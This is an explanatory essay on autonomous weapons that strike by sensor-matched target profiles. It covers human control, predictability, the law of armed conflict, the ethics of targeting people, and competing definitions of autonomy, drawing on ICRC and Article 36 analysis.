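# Autonomy, human control and the predictability of force in weapons that choose targets by sensor

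## Weapons that strike when a sensor finds a match

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets from sensor data without a further human decision. A person activates it by switching it on, launching it or laying it in the ground, and it then strikes whatever its sensors match to a stored description of a target. States agreed limits on one such weapon, the contact mine at sea, as early as 1907. Newer examples include guns that defend warships against missiles and some of the drones that circle over a battlefield until they detect a target to dive on.

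The debate about these weapons involves three ideas. Autonomy is how much of the choice of target people leave to the weapon once it is activated. Human control is the means by which people decide and limit what the weapon strikes. These means are its design, the settings they choose before use, and supervision, in which a person watches the activated weapon and can stop it. Predictability is how well a user can say beforehand what the weapon will do and what it will hit. Whether more autonomy means less human control and predictability depends on how the weapon works.

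Governments discuss the subject mainly in a group of government experts under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty has 128 states parties, which decide by consensus. JURIST reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) that in November 2026 those states gave the expert group two years to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body with a recognised role in the law of armed conflict, has pressed for binding rules and has written much of the legal analysis that others debate.

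### Sensor, analysis, force

Richard Moyes runs Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises the development and use of weapons. In a discussion paper of August 2019, he described all of these weapons as following the same three-step process. First, sensors produce data about the weapon's surroundings, such as heat, weight, sound or a radar echo. Second, a machine analyses the data, essentially by comparing them with a target profile, the set of sensor readings that triggers the weapon to apply force. Third, if the readings match and any other conditions in the system allow it, the weapon applies force at a particular place and time.

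People choose the sensor, write the profile and decide over what area and for how long the process may operate. No person takes part once it is running. Moyes calls this area and duration an "envelope", and much of the later argument about control concerns how large it may be.

This sequence does not require artificial intelligence, or even a computer. In a pressure-operated anti-personnel mine, the plate is the sensor, the compression of a spring is the analysis, and the explosion is the force. A common profile for such a mine is any weight above 10 kilograms. Some torpedoes follow the same steps to match the sound of a ship, as do some counter-missile systems to match a radar signature. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, likewise includes both technically crude and complex weapons and treats AI as optional.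 Machine learning can, however, change how designers build a profile and how well anyone understands it.

Moyes had a diplomatic purpose in describing the weapons this way. Governments have argued for years over what "autonomy" means, and some would count only very advanced systems that do not yet exist. Moyes (2019) pointed out in *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems* that nobody has to settle what autonomy or human control is to agree that a weapon goes from sensing to applying force without a person in between, so the discussion can start before that argument ends. The resulting category is broad enough to include both a spring-loaded mine and a drone with an image classifier, and Moyes accepts this. He does not claim that everything in the category is objectionable, and he notes that some anti-missile systems have caused little concern.

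### A "where and when" or a "what"

With most weapons, such as a rifle, an ordinary artillery shell or an aircraft bomb, a commander judges that the target will be at a certain place at a certain time and sends force there. Moyes calls this applying force to a "where and when". The weapon needs no description of the target, which can be anything that has a location. With an autonomous weapon, the commander applies force to a "what". People describe a type of thing in advance, and the weapon strikes where and when its sensor data match that description. Moyes took the contrast from remarks that the scholar Heather Roff made at a CCW meeting in 2016.

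Suppose an artillery officer learns that enemy armoured vehicles have stopped in fields beside a village road. The officer can fire an ordinary high-explosive shell or, from the same gun, a SMArt 155, which releases two smaller munitions above the area. Each munition scans the ground as it descends and fires a metal slug at an object whose heat and shape match a profile meant for armoured fighting vehicles. If it finds no match, it destroys itself. In a 2021 Article 36 podcast, Moyes described existing weapons of this general sort as searching a few hectares for a few seconds.

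| Moment | What the officer knows with the ordinary shell | What the officer knows with the SMArt 155 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking aim | Which vehicles to hit, where they stand, and whatever reports say about people nearby | Which ground to search, what type of object the profile describes, and whatever reports say about everything on that ground |
| Firing (activation, for the SMArt 155) | Where the shell should land and when, within the normal error of the gun | Where the munitions should come out and roughly when; not which object they will strike, or whether they will strike one |
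| Flight | Nothing new, unless an observer reports a change; the officer cannot call the shell back | The same |
| Search | No such stage | Nothing about what the sensors are picking up |
| Impact | Force arrives at the chosen place, whatever stands there by now | Force arrives wherever a match occurred |
| Afterwards | What observers can see of the damage | What observers can see, including for the first time which object the munition hit |

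The two shells differ in what the officer has to know before firing. With an ordinary shell, the officer has to know what is at the target point and around it, whereas with the SMArt 155 the officer has to know what, anywhere in the search area, would fit the profile. The table doesn't list accuracy or the ability to stop the weapon, though people might expect it to, because neither distinguishes the two shells. Neither shell can be recalled once it leaves the barrel. An ordinary shell can hit the wrong house because of bad intelligence or land in the wrong field because of a mechanical fault, while the sensor-triggered munition may hit a vehicle squarely and with much less explosive.

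A civilian vehicle may also match the weapon's target profile. A strike set off by a person or thing that the user did not mean to attack is called a false trigger. It is not a malfunction, because the sensor readings matched the profile. Moyes cites a 2010 legal commentary by Gro Nystuen and Stuart Casey-Maslen that names the SMArt 155. They did not know of any analysis comparing its profile with the heat and shape of objects in common civilian use. They thought its use was more likely to be lawful in a desert full of military vehicles than in a town where military and civilian vehicles mix. The munition is the same in both places, so the difference depends on what the officer knows about what else is there.

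A sensor alone does not make a weapon autonomous. Some ordinary shells carry a fuze that senses the ground and detonates the shell just above it. Moyes excludes them because the shell's path makes that reading inevitable, so a person has still fixed the place. Guided missiles are harder to classify. An operator may pick out one object, say a radar signal on a screen, and the missile then follows it. The operator has chosen the object but has not set the exact place or time of impact. Moyes puts such weapons in a separate category, and the ICRC also excludes weapons whose only autonomy lies in navigating or in locking on to a target that someone has already defined. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends on whether a person picked the individual object.

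### What the user does not choose

Someone activates the weapon, and something in the surroundings later sets it off. The ICRC bases its whole case on this feature. It writes in the introduction to its position paper that the user "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", or the precise time or place of the strike.

That sentence makes two claims. The claim that the user does not choose the individual target is true of every autonomous weapon by definition, but how much the user knows varies widely. The crew of a warship that switches on a close-in defence gun during a missile attack can be fairly sure what will trigger it and that it will fire near the ship, perhaps within the minute. Someone who launches a munition that seeks out and strikes enemy radars knows what sort of signal will attract it, but perhaps not which radar will transmit first. A soldier who lays a mine may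 have no idea who will tread on it or in what year. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a short paper for diplomats, says more carefully that users "likely will not know" who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

Armed forces accept knowing less about where and when these weapons will strike because the weapons offer military advantages. A user can hit an object without knowing exactly where it is, or leave a weapon waiting for one that has not arrived yet. A machine can also respond to an incoming missile faster than a person could, and a sensor that directs a small charge onto a vehicle may spare the user from shelling the whole field.

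Current practice limits users' uncertainty about what these weapons will strike, at least outside minefields. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. Many of the weapons are fixed in place. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, describes past use in much the same way, but adds that newer weapons cover larger areas for longer and may come to use target profiles that are more complex or that change. Both organisations want new law and have no obvious motive to flatter existing practice, so their agreement that most of it has been fairly confined deserves some weight. Because past use was confined in this way, the record of ship-defence guns is weak evidence about a drone that searches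 a district for an hour.

### Tools that advise a person

Software that suggests targets to a person, however advanced, is not an autonomous weapon. Militaries call such tools decision-support systems. One might sift drone video and intercepted calls to produce a list of buildings to bomb; a person then approves an entry and sends an aircraft to a known address at a known hour. Because the person still determines where and when force is used, the ICRC leaves these tools out of its analysis of autonomous weapons. Elizabeth Minor, an adviser to Article 36, made the same distinction in the 2021 podcast. She said a system falls outside the category if someone reviews what the computer has recognised, "no matter how inadequate that might be".

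Her aside matters because the distinction depends on whether a human makes a decision, regardless of how good that decision is. An officer who approves fifty suggestions in an hour may add very little to them. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, complain of more attacks "with scant human evaluation" and want states to stop using AI to recommend targets until there are rules for it. They treat AI target recommendation as a separate problem from autonomous weapons, with its own dangers.

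A system's hardware does not always show whether it strikes without an operator's approval. In *Sensor-based targeting systems*, Anna Turek points out that the same targeting system may trigger the weapon itself in one mode and only make suggestions to an operator in another. Turek would therefore regulate the targeting system in both modes. This is a sensible response to the danger that operators will approve suggestions without properly assessing them, but the modes still differ, because in the advisory mode an operator can look at the particular object and refuse.

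### The legal terms

International humanitarian law, which governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight, places its duties on people, not weapons. The rules that matter most for autonomous weapons are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC also regards these rules as customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty.

Most of these rules apply to an "attack", which the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition therefore covers fire from a defensive gun as well as bombing by an aircraft, and every strike by an autonomous weapon has to satisfy the rules on attacks. Lawyers disagree about whether multiple strikes after one activation count as one attack or several, and about when the attack begins.

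The principle of distinction requires parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Parties may not attack soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. An attack is indiscriminate, and unlawful, if it is not directed at a specific military objective, or if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

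An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank generally qualifies by its nature. A hotel qualifies only while troops are staying in it, and a requisitioned civilian lorry only while it is carrying soldiers to the front. This makes the law difficult to apply to a weapon that may strike an hour after activation, because the lorry can unload its soldiers and go back to carrying civilian goods without any change in its shape or engine heat.

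Proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker should expect to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is based on what the people who planned or launched the attack could reasonably foresee at the time, and it includes no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. Both the expected harm and the anticipated advantage depend on where and when the strike happens. For example, an attack on a tank beside a full school would be expected to harm more civilians than an attack on the same tank on an empty road.

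Attackers must take precautions to spare civilians as far as is feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances, taking both military and humanitarian considerations into account. They must do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful, a duty known as target verification. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances prevent it. If it emerges, even after the attack has begun, that the target is not lawful or that civilians would suffer excessive harm, attackers must do what they feasibly can to cancel or halt the attack. With an autonomous weapon, this last duty is of practical use only if someone can notice the problem and can still stop the strike.

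## Target profiles: what sets the weapon off, and when the target is a person

No sensor detects a tank as such, so a designer who wants a weapon to strike tanks has to pick measurable qualities that tanks usually have, such as heat or shape, and set limits for them. Nor can a sensor measure whether something is "enemy", "military" or "a lawful target", so a target profile can represent these categories only through measurable qualities that tend to go with them. Moyes, in his paper for Article 36, therefore calls a target profile "always only an approximation of intent".

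The approximation can cause a false trigger, or it can fail to match an intended target, which the weapon then passes by.

### Mines and warm engines

The choice of sensor limits how well a designer can describe a target. With a pressure plate alone, the designer can specify only how hard the target presses, and with a trip wire alone, only how hard it pulls. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". But the common version that Moyes describes explodes under any load of more than 10 kilograms, whether it comes from an enemy soldier, a farmer, a two-year-old child or a goat.

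An anti-vehicle mine works in the same way, but with more explosive and a higher threshold, 150 kilograms in Moyes's example. Far fewer things press that hard, and a person standing still on the plate normally does not. But the plate responds to force, and a moving body can exert several times its own weight. In 2001, sports scientists at Loughborough University, working for the British organisation Landmine Action, found that a skipping child could easily exceed 150 kilograms and that someone jumping down from the back of a van could also set off an anti-vehicle mine. A 40-kilogram child would only have to land with a force just under four times their body weight.

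| Profile | What the user means to strike | What else matches |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure above 10 kg | Enemy soldiers on foot | Civilians, including small children; wounded soldiers; animals; vehicles |
| Pressure above 150 kg | Enemy vehicles | Tractors, buses and lorries; a skipping child; a person jumping down from a van |
| Heat of a vehicle engine | Enemy armoured vehicles | Any civilian or friendly vehicle with a warm engine |
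| Sound of one particular enemy ship | That ship | Few other objects, if any |

Governments already treat such thresholds as something to regulate. In negotiations on mines, they argued over anti-handling devices, which detonate an anti-vehicle mine when someone disturbs it, and over fuzes so sensitive that a person might set them off. Either feature could make an anti-vehicle mine work much like an anti-personnel mine, which most states have banned.

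The engine-heat profile in the table is also Moyes's example. He imagines a commander who wants to destroy enemy armoured vehicles and has a weapon that detects the heat of vehicle engines in general. If the weapon can strike only once, its chance of hitting an armoured vehicle depends on how many civilian vehicles are around. Suppose a valley contains five armoured vehicles and fifteen lorries and tractors, all with warm engines, and the weapon is equally likely to come across any of them first. It has a 25 per cent chance of hitting an armoured vehicle.

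Now suppose the designer narrows the profile by adding a requirement about shape, so that four of the five armoured vehicles match but only three of the fifteen civilian ones do. The chance that the strike hits an armoured vehicle rises to four in seven, or about 57 per cent, but one armoured vehicle can now drive past unharmed. A still narrower profile would spare more tractors and miss more armoured vehicles, especially if their crews covered them with branches or blankets. A user will therefore want a narrow profile if they fear hitting bystanders more than missing the enemy, and a broad one if the reverse is true.

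A narrower profile helps less if the armoured vehicles have left the valley before the weapon arrives. It still cuts the number of vehicles that could set the weapon off from fifteen to three, but anything the weapon strikes will be civilian. The surroundings therefore matter as well as the profile, and Moyes accepts that a crude profile may be tolerable if the user controls the surroundings strictly enough.

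The user also has to know what else fits the target profile. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against enemy troop carriers where the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. It also considers an attack indiscriminate if the user does not know what else might trigger the weapon. Moyes does not expect a commander to know the sensor values, but he expects testers to have found out what else matches the profile and told the commander. If they test a heat-seeking weapon only on armoured vehicles and then report that it targets armoured vehicles, they have learned how often it misses its intended targets but not what else triggers it.

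### Defining features and stand-ins

Some profiles use a feature that the target cannot do without. A radar works by transmitting, so a munition that homes in on the transmissions of a particular military radar responds to the activity that makes the radar useful to the enemy. The crew can escape by switching the radar off, but then they cannot see aircraft with it, so the attacker gains something even if the munition misses. Such a profile can still match the wrong radar, because both sides may operate the same model, and a profile that accepts a wide range of signals might include a radar at a civilian airport.

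Other profiles have to use features that only tend to accompany the target. The ICRC compares two weapons. One responds to the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of a type of enemy submarine. The other is meant to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to set off the first weapon, but civilians fleeing in similar trucks could easily set off the second, however good its sensors.

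Profiles learned from images also rely on stand-in features, but the designers may not know which ones. In machine learning, developers give a program thousands of labelled pictures, some showing tanks and some not, and the program adjusts its settings until its answers agree with the labels. Nobody tells the program what a tank looks like, so it may rely on the turret and tracks, or on shadows, textures or backgrounds that happened to be common in the pictures of tanks. Moyes notes that objects that wrongly match such a profile may look nothing like the target to a person.

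The 10-kilogram mine has about the crudest profile possible, but anyone can work out what will match it. A trained image classifier might produce far fewer false triggers, but its user could find them harder to predict. Testing reduces that uncertainty without yielding a rule as simple as "more than 10 kilograms". Moyes would require users to understand their profiles, including what can match them by mistake, and points out that this would limit how designers can use machine learning.

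### Profiles that change after activation

A profile could also change while the weapon is in use, if its program keeps learning from sensor data or builds a profile of its own. Germany argued in 2019 that weapons which work without predefined goals were the proper subject of the international talks. Moyes thinks the talks should cover more than these weapons, but that they are a good candidate for prohibition. A commander who judged an attack lawful before activation would have relied on a profile that no longer applied. The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion from existing law. It thinks a weapon is likely to be indiscriminate by nature if learning can alter how it functions after activation.

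Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. Moyes argues that it would defeat the purpose of this review to approve a weapon knowing that its target profile will change and then not review the later changes, since what counts as a target is central to whether a weapon is lawful. His argument is convincing where a change could add things to the profile. It is less convincing for a weapon that could only remove things from its profile during use, because that could cause misses but no new false triggers. The rule he suggests would prohibit both, but it would still let armed forces load a different profile between uses, provided that they had approved it and the commander understood it.

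### Profiles of things to be spared

Participants in the international talks have several times suggested giving a weapon a second profile, for things whose presence should stop it from firing. The usual example is a weapon that deactivates when it detects an ambulance. If the same commander launches the same weapon in the same place, adding a second profile can only reduce the number of strikes, and some of the strikes it prevents would have hit civilians or medical staff.

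Moyes has several objections. The law presumes that people and things are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas a list of protected profiles protects only what is on it and puts pressure on civilians to make themselves recognisable. The second profile will also produce errors, because many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances and their markings are not always visible. If fighters learn that a red cross stops certain weapons, respect for the emblem may decline. Using two profiles also makes it harder for a commander to predict what the weapon will do.

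Moyes's most important objection is that commanders might respond by launching the weapon in places they know little about, trusting it to deal with whatever is there. If the second profile prevented half of the strikes that would otherwise hit civilians, but commanders then launched the weapon three times as often in similar places, civilians would suffer one and a half times as many strikes as before. He is warning about incentives and gives no evidence that commanders would react this way.

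He proposes that users estimating the civilian harm from an attack should not assume the weapon will recognise and avoid civilians. The weapon could still have the second profile, which could save lives, but the profile could not justify an attack that would be unlawful without it. The ICRC likewise holds that a technical feature does not in itself fulfil the duty to take precautions. One drawback is that an armed force would have less reason to pay for a safeguard its commanders could not count on.

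Moyes makes an exception of sorts for ship defence. A missile-defence gun might automatically stop firing when radar detects the signature of an aircraft about to cross the line of fire. Few kinds of protected object appear in that setting, and they appear in recognisable ways. He would accept this feature as long as the crew did not treat it as a reason to leave the gun on all the time or watch it less closely.

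### The moral objection to targeting people

Apart from mines, armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against objects. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) mentions reports of sentry guns with an autonomous mode for firing at people, but the ICRC knew of none in service that fired without remote authorisation from a person.

In Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), the legal researcher Maya Brehm separates two objections to weapons that target people by sensor. One is that they may strike the wrong people, such as civilians or surrendered soldiers. The other is that killing people this way wrongs even those the law allows an attacker to kill.

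The second objection is moral, that a weapon with a profile for people applies force to a source of sensor data without anyone considering the person who produced the data. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, told a CCW meeting in 2016 that people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". The ICRC adds that a soldier with an enemy in view can decide not to shoot, even when shooting would be lawful. If an autonomous weapon kills the same person, its user can explain that the sensor readings matched the profile, but may have no reason to give for killing that person in those circumstances.

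One difficulty is that soldiers have long killed people they never saw. A gunner who shells a trench does not consider each soldier in it. The ICRC answers that the gunner at least chose that trench at that moment, so the decision is directly connected to the deaths. On this view, the attacker must have decided on the particular attack but need not see the victim.

People inside military vehicles present a harder problem. When an autonomous weapon destroys a tank, its crew die because their vehicle matched a profile, and no one decided on that particular attack either. Moyes says his argument is against profiles intended to identify people, not against all harm to them. That distinction is workable for a treaty, but it is less clear why a soldier's dignity should depend on whether the sensor detected a body or a tank. The ICRC wrote in 2018 that the ethical concerns might rule out anti-personnel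 systems and could even limit weapons aimed at objects, depending on the danger to human life.

Opinion polls give the objection some support. The ICRC cites a 2017 Ipsos survey in which 56 per cent of 11,500 respondents in 25 countries opposed autonomous weapons and 24 per cent favoured them. In a smaller 2011 study, AJung Moon and two colleagues found that 81 per cent opposed autonomous weapons but only 53 per cent opposed remotely controlled drones, so a large part of the opposition was to autonomy itself. However, some of those respondents distrusted the technology, while others wanted people to remain responsible or thought that humans should always make life-or-death decisions. The figures therefore do not show how many would still object to a weapon that made no mistakes.

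### A person's status can change in seconds

Soldiers gain legal protection when they surrender or are badly wounded, and civilians regain it when they stop taking part in the fighting. These changes can happen suddenly, but someone who activates a weapon against people has to judge the status of whoever will trigger it before knowing who that will be or what the person will be doing.

The ICRC gives examples of how little a sensor reading might reveal. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may move much like one about to raise a rifle and fire. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain or stagger towards the enemy for help. Even among people, no signal of surrender has a single agreed meaning. Belgium and France, for instance, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a sign of a wish to negotiate.

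Whether a civilian is protected from attack can depend on facts that leave no physical trace, such as motive. A camera might record the same scene whether a civilian steals weapons from a military base for private gain or to help the other side. A civilian who steals for private gain remains protected, but stealing to help the other side counts as taking part in the fighting, and an attack on that person is lawful while the theft lasts.

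Human soldiers also misread such situations, often under fire, and a machine does not panic or seek revenge. But a soldier can use the surroundings and recent events to interpret a gesture, and can hesitate. The ICRC thinks a general profile written in advance is unlikely to cover the endless range of signals that a person is protected, and finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using these weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violations.

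The law also forbids denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that if a commander sent out a swarm of weapons that could not recognise surrender or unconsciousness, they might strike many soldiers who were already out of the fight, and that this could amount to denial of quarter even if each of those soldiers had been a lawful target a minute earlier.

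### Biased markers

A designer could try to reduce these errors with a profile for enemy fighters, but it would need markers that separate them from everyone else. A uniform is one possible marker, but many fighters do not wear one, and a soldier who surrenders is usually still in uniform. A firearm is another, but Brehm of Article 36 argues that detecting one would not be enough to make its holder a lawful target, even if combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location.

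Patterns of behaviour are even more doubtful. In what the United States called signature strikes, drone crews attacked groups of men whose activity resembled that of militants, without knowing who they were. Although people took part in every decision, critics objected that the categories did not match the legal ones and that the evidence was too weak. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017) faults profiling in general for putting a person under suspicion because of what other people with similar characteristics have done.

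Errors of this kind may fall mainly on particular groups. Moyes cites a suggestion, made in discussions of American drone strikes, that assessors could assume dead men of military age had been combatants. He asks why officials who accept that assumption when counting the dead would not also accept it when choosing targets. A designer might openly write sex or age into a profile, or a machine-learning program might pick up either one unnoticed from records in which people had treated young men as fighters.

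Moyes notes that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly forbid using age, race or gender to identify combatants in a war between states, although he thinks these markers alone would not satisfy the attacker's duties. Brehm applies a general ban on adverse distinction, meaning worse treatment because of race, sex, religion or similar characteristics, to the conduct of hostilities. On her reading, male civilians of military age would have the same protection from attack as other civilians.

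### What would remain with a perfect sensor

A sensor that measured every face, movement and weapon without error would no longer detect some groups less accurately than others. That would remove one source of bias, but it would not correct a biased target profile. If the profile treated every man near a certain building as a fighter, a perfect sensor would make the weapon apply that rule more consistently.

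The legal difficulty would also remain, because perfect measurements of a raised arm do not show whether the person means to surrender or to throw something, and a camera cannot show why a thief took a rifle. Overcoming it would require software that correctly determined, at the moment of the strike, whether each person could lawfully be attacked. Such software would stop the weapon from hitting protected people by mistake and from selecting civilians because of biased markers. The only part of the legal argument left would be the ICRC's view that people themselves must judge whether an attack is lawful.

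If the weapon were flawless, only the moral objection would remain entirely intact. The ICRC said in 2018 that a weapon might be highly predictable and reliable in attacking combatants and still raise concerns about human agency and dignity. But if the flawless weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban would mean accepting additional civilian deaths so that a person decided on each attack. Supporters of autonomous weapons make this argument, which the ICRC regards as contentious without evidence that the weapons would reduce harm. In that case, a person would have reason to support a ban only if they thought that the manner of killing mattered in itself.

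Brehm calls promises of such machines "imaginary techno-fixes" and argues that future inventions should not guide decisions about disarmament today. She has a good point about present policy, because the thought experiment assumes software that correctly identifies intentions in battle. Until someone can show that such software works, the risk of killing protected people supports restrictions, even without agreement about dignity.

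### Clearing the area of civilians

Another reply is to change the surroundings. If no civilians can enter an area, a weapon there does not have to distinguish them from soldiers, and a profile that describes a human being, without markers of age, dress or behaviour, may be enough. The CCW's rules on mines offer a precedent, since they allow certain mines only inside a marked perimeter monitored by soldiers and protected by fences or other means. Moyes thinks existing law might permit weapons against people only under conditions like these.

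Keeping civilians out is difficult, because fences decay and the soldiers who watch them may have to flee. Turkish security forces laid anti-personnel mines in a military zone around their station, and a boy, Erkan Erol, followed his sheep into it and lost a leg. In 2006 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the state had not meant to endanger him, but found that it had violated his right to life by failing to take all the measures necessary to keep him safe. The case, which Brehm discusses, concerned human rights law and not the rules on attacks in war, but it shows how much responsibility a state takes on when it relies on nobody entering an area.

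Brehm also fears that the burden of proof will gradually shift from the attacker, where the law puts it, to the people in the area. Once an army has declared an area closed, it may start to treat anyone found there as a target unless they can show otherwise. Even an area with no civilians may contain soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Fencing off the area does not protect them or answer the moral objection.

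### Existing law and the proposed ban

Reuters reported in March that Russia and the United States, among others, opposed new binding instruments because they considered existing law sufficient (Al-Monitor, 2026). The argument has some merit when the targets are people. The law already forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered, so a commander who cannot use a weapon without hitting them may not use it. A complete ban would also prohibit any lawful uses, such as briefly guarding a closed perimeter during a battle.

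Brehm, though a critic of these weapons, concedes part of this. Police may normally use lethal force only against someone whose own conduct poses an imminent threat, but the law of armed conflict allows soldiers to attack people because they belong to the enemy's forces. She therefore sees some room for lawful use of autonomous weapons in battle, but is more doubtful once the target profile includes human shapes. She cites two military lawyers, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who go much further. They envisage algorithms that measure doubt, with a threshold that users could adjust. Such algorithms would address uncertain identification, but someone would still have to choose the threshold, which would include deciding how many protected people the weapon might be expected to strike by mistake.

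Moyes answers the claim that existing law is enough by asking governments what they think it requires. May a weapon have a profile for human beings as such? May it select people by apparent age, race or gender? May a commander use a profile without knowing what it catches by mistake? He doubts that the governments expressing confidence in the law would give the same answers. If they would not, existing law may leave each army to set its own limits, even if the wording is strict.

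The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are designed or used to attack people directly. It points out that states have often protected people more strictly than objects. They renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and banned blinding lasers in 1995, both before the weapons had come into wide use. They first tried restricting anti-personnel mines, in 1980 and 1996, but most then concluded that the restrictions had not worked and agreed to a ban in 1997. Anti-vehicle mines remained lawful. The ICRC concludes that a ban is easier to achieve before armies come to depend on a weapon.

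The effect of a ban on targeting people would depend heavily on its wording. Article 36's Brehm criticises a German army paper of October 2019 that proposed to prohibit only certain lethal systems and left out weapons intended primarily for use against objects. Under that proposal, an army could use a multipurpose weapon against people. The ICRC's phrase "designed or used" would cover such use. A ban on targeting people would still not protect a family in a lorry that matched a profile for military vehicles, so both organisations also want limits on weapons aimed at objects.

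The ban is still a proposal. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the CCW's November decision contained no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. JURIST attributed the lack of one to opposition from the United States and Russia.

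## Degrees of autonomy in choosing targets

A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to define them, and governments have argued about the definition since 2014. They disagree partly because people use "autonomous" to describe both how much a weapon does without help and whether it strikes a target that no person chose. A cruise missile may fly itself for several hours, comparing the ground below with a stored map, to reach a building that an officer has chosen. A landmine does much less without help, but it explodes under whoever steps on it, without anyone choosing that person as the target.

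### Loops, labels and numbered levels

The most common scale describes a person's place in the machine's "loop" of sensing and acting. If a human is in the loop, the machine waits for a person before continuing. If a human is on the loop, the machine continues by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the human is out of the loop, nobody can intervene.

The US Department of Defense uses similar categories in its directive on autonomy in weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the department calls a weapon with a human in the loop "semi-autonomous", meaning that the weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States explained that its category of autonomous weapons includes those that an operator supervises and can override.

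The loop scale leaves out what the machine is doing. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2015 paper for an American think tank, Scharre and Horowitz point out that a toaster and a mine both leave the human out of the loop once someone has activated them. "On the loop" can also suggest more control than a person has. Scharre and Horowitz accept that a missile-defence crew may not have time to prevent a mistaken strike, although the crew can shut the system down before it makes another.

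Another scale ranks machines by complexity, from automatic through automated to autonomous. A trip wire is automatic because it responds mechanically, and a self-driving car is automated because it follows elaborate rules. Some people reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn, or that behave in ways nobody could predict by inspecting their code. The labels have no clear boundaries, so people can disagree about how to classify the same weapon. In 2018, the United Kingdom told the CCW expert group that the Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against missiles, could detect a target but could not both detect and select one through its own reasoning. The Pentagon, by contrast, wrote its definition of an autonomous weapon to describe systems like the Phalanx.

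The United States also objects that advances in engineering would soon make any definition based on technical sophistication obsolete. It compares a weapon's software to a rocket engine, which the law of war treats the same whether the fuel is solid or liquid. The ICRC, which wants much stricter rules than the United States does, likewise treats "automated" and "autonomous" as interchangeable in its legal analysis.

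Numbered levels promise more precision. Noel Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapts a five-level scale from research on how people supervise machines:

- At level 1, a commander who knows the situation in the target area deliberates over a specific attack and can call it off.
- At level 2, a computer suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
- At level 3, the computer suggests one target and a person approves it.
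- At level 4, the attack goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a short time.
- At level 5, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself.

Sharkey considers level 1 ideal and level 2 acceptable if the person has enough time to think. He rejects the other three. He supports his objection to level 3 with an experiment by M. L. Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators working at level 3 became significantly less accurate. His example for level 4 is the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people.

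The scale distinguishes between arrangements that are all called "in the loop", since a person makes the decision at each of the first three levels. Even the United States, which rejects "levels" of autonomy, agrees that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises little judgment. But the scale combines who proposes the target with how carefully a person considers it. An operator with one suggestion, an hour and a separate source of information may decide better than an operator with five suggestions and ten seconds. Level 5 also covers both a munition that searches a field for a few seconds and a mine that waits for years. Other writers number their levels differently, and Scharre and Horowitz note that an American defence advisory board abandoned levels in 2012.

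### Autonomous at which task?

Scharre and Horowitz conclude that people use "autonomy" for three separate things: the relationship between person and machine, the machine's complexity, and the task the machine performs. A weapon can rank high on one and low on another. A cruise missile is complex, and its crew may be unable to recall it, but all it does alone is find its way to a chosen building. A mine determines its victim alone, though it is a very simple machine. A ship-defence gun also picks out its own targets, while a crew watches it. Calling one of these weapons "more autonomous" than another therefore means little without naming the task.

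The three dimensions are independent in principle, but greater complexity often lets people hand over a task they would otherwise have kept. A pressure plate cannot tell a tank from a bus, so an army that wants a weapon to search a town for tanks needs far more complex software. Governments therefore have some reason to worry about artificial intelligence in weapons, even though complexity and autonomy are different things.

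Choosing a target involves a series of tasks. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026), a study in international law, describes NATO's process. Political leaders approve the kinds of target that forces may consider. Analysts find and describe candidates, reviewers check the intelligence and the legality of an attack, and commanders rank the targets and approve them. Just before the strike, the crew confirms that the object in front of them is the approved target. In principle, people could delegate any of these steps to a machine.

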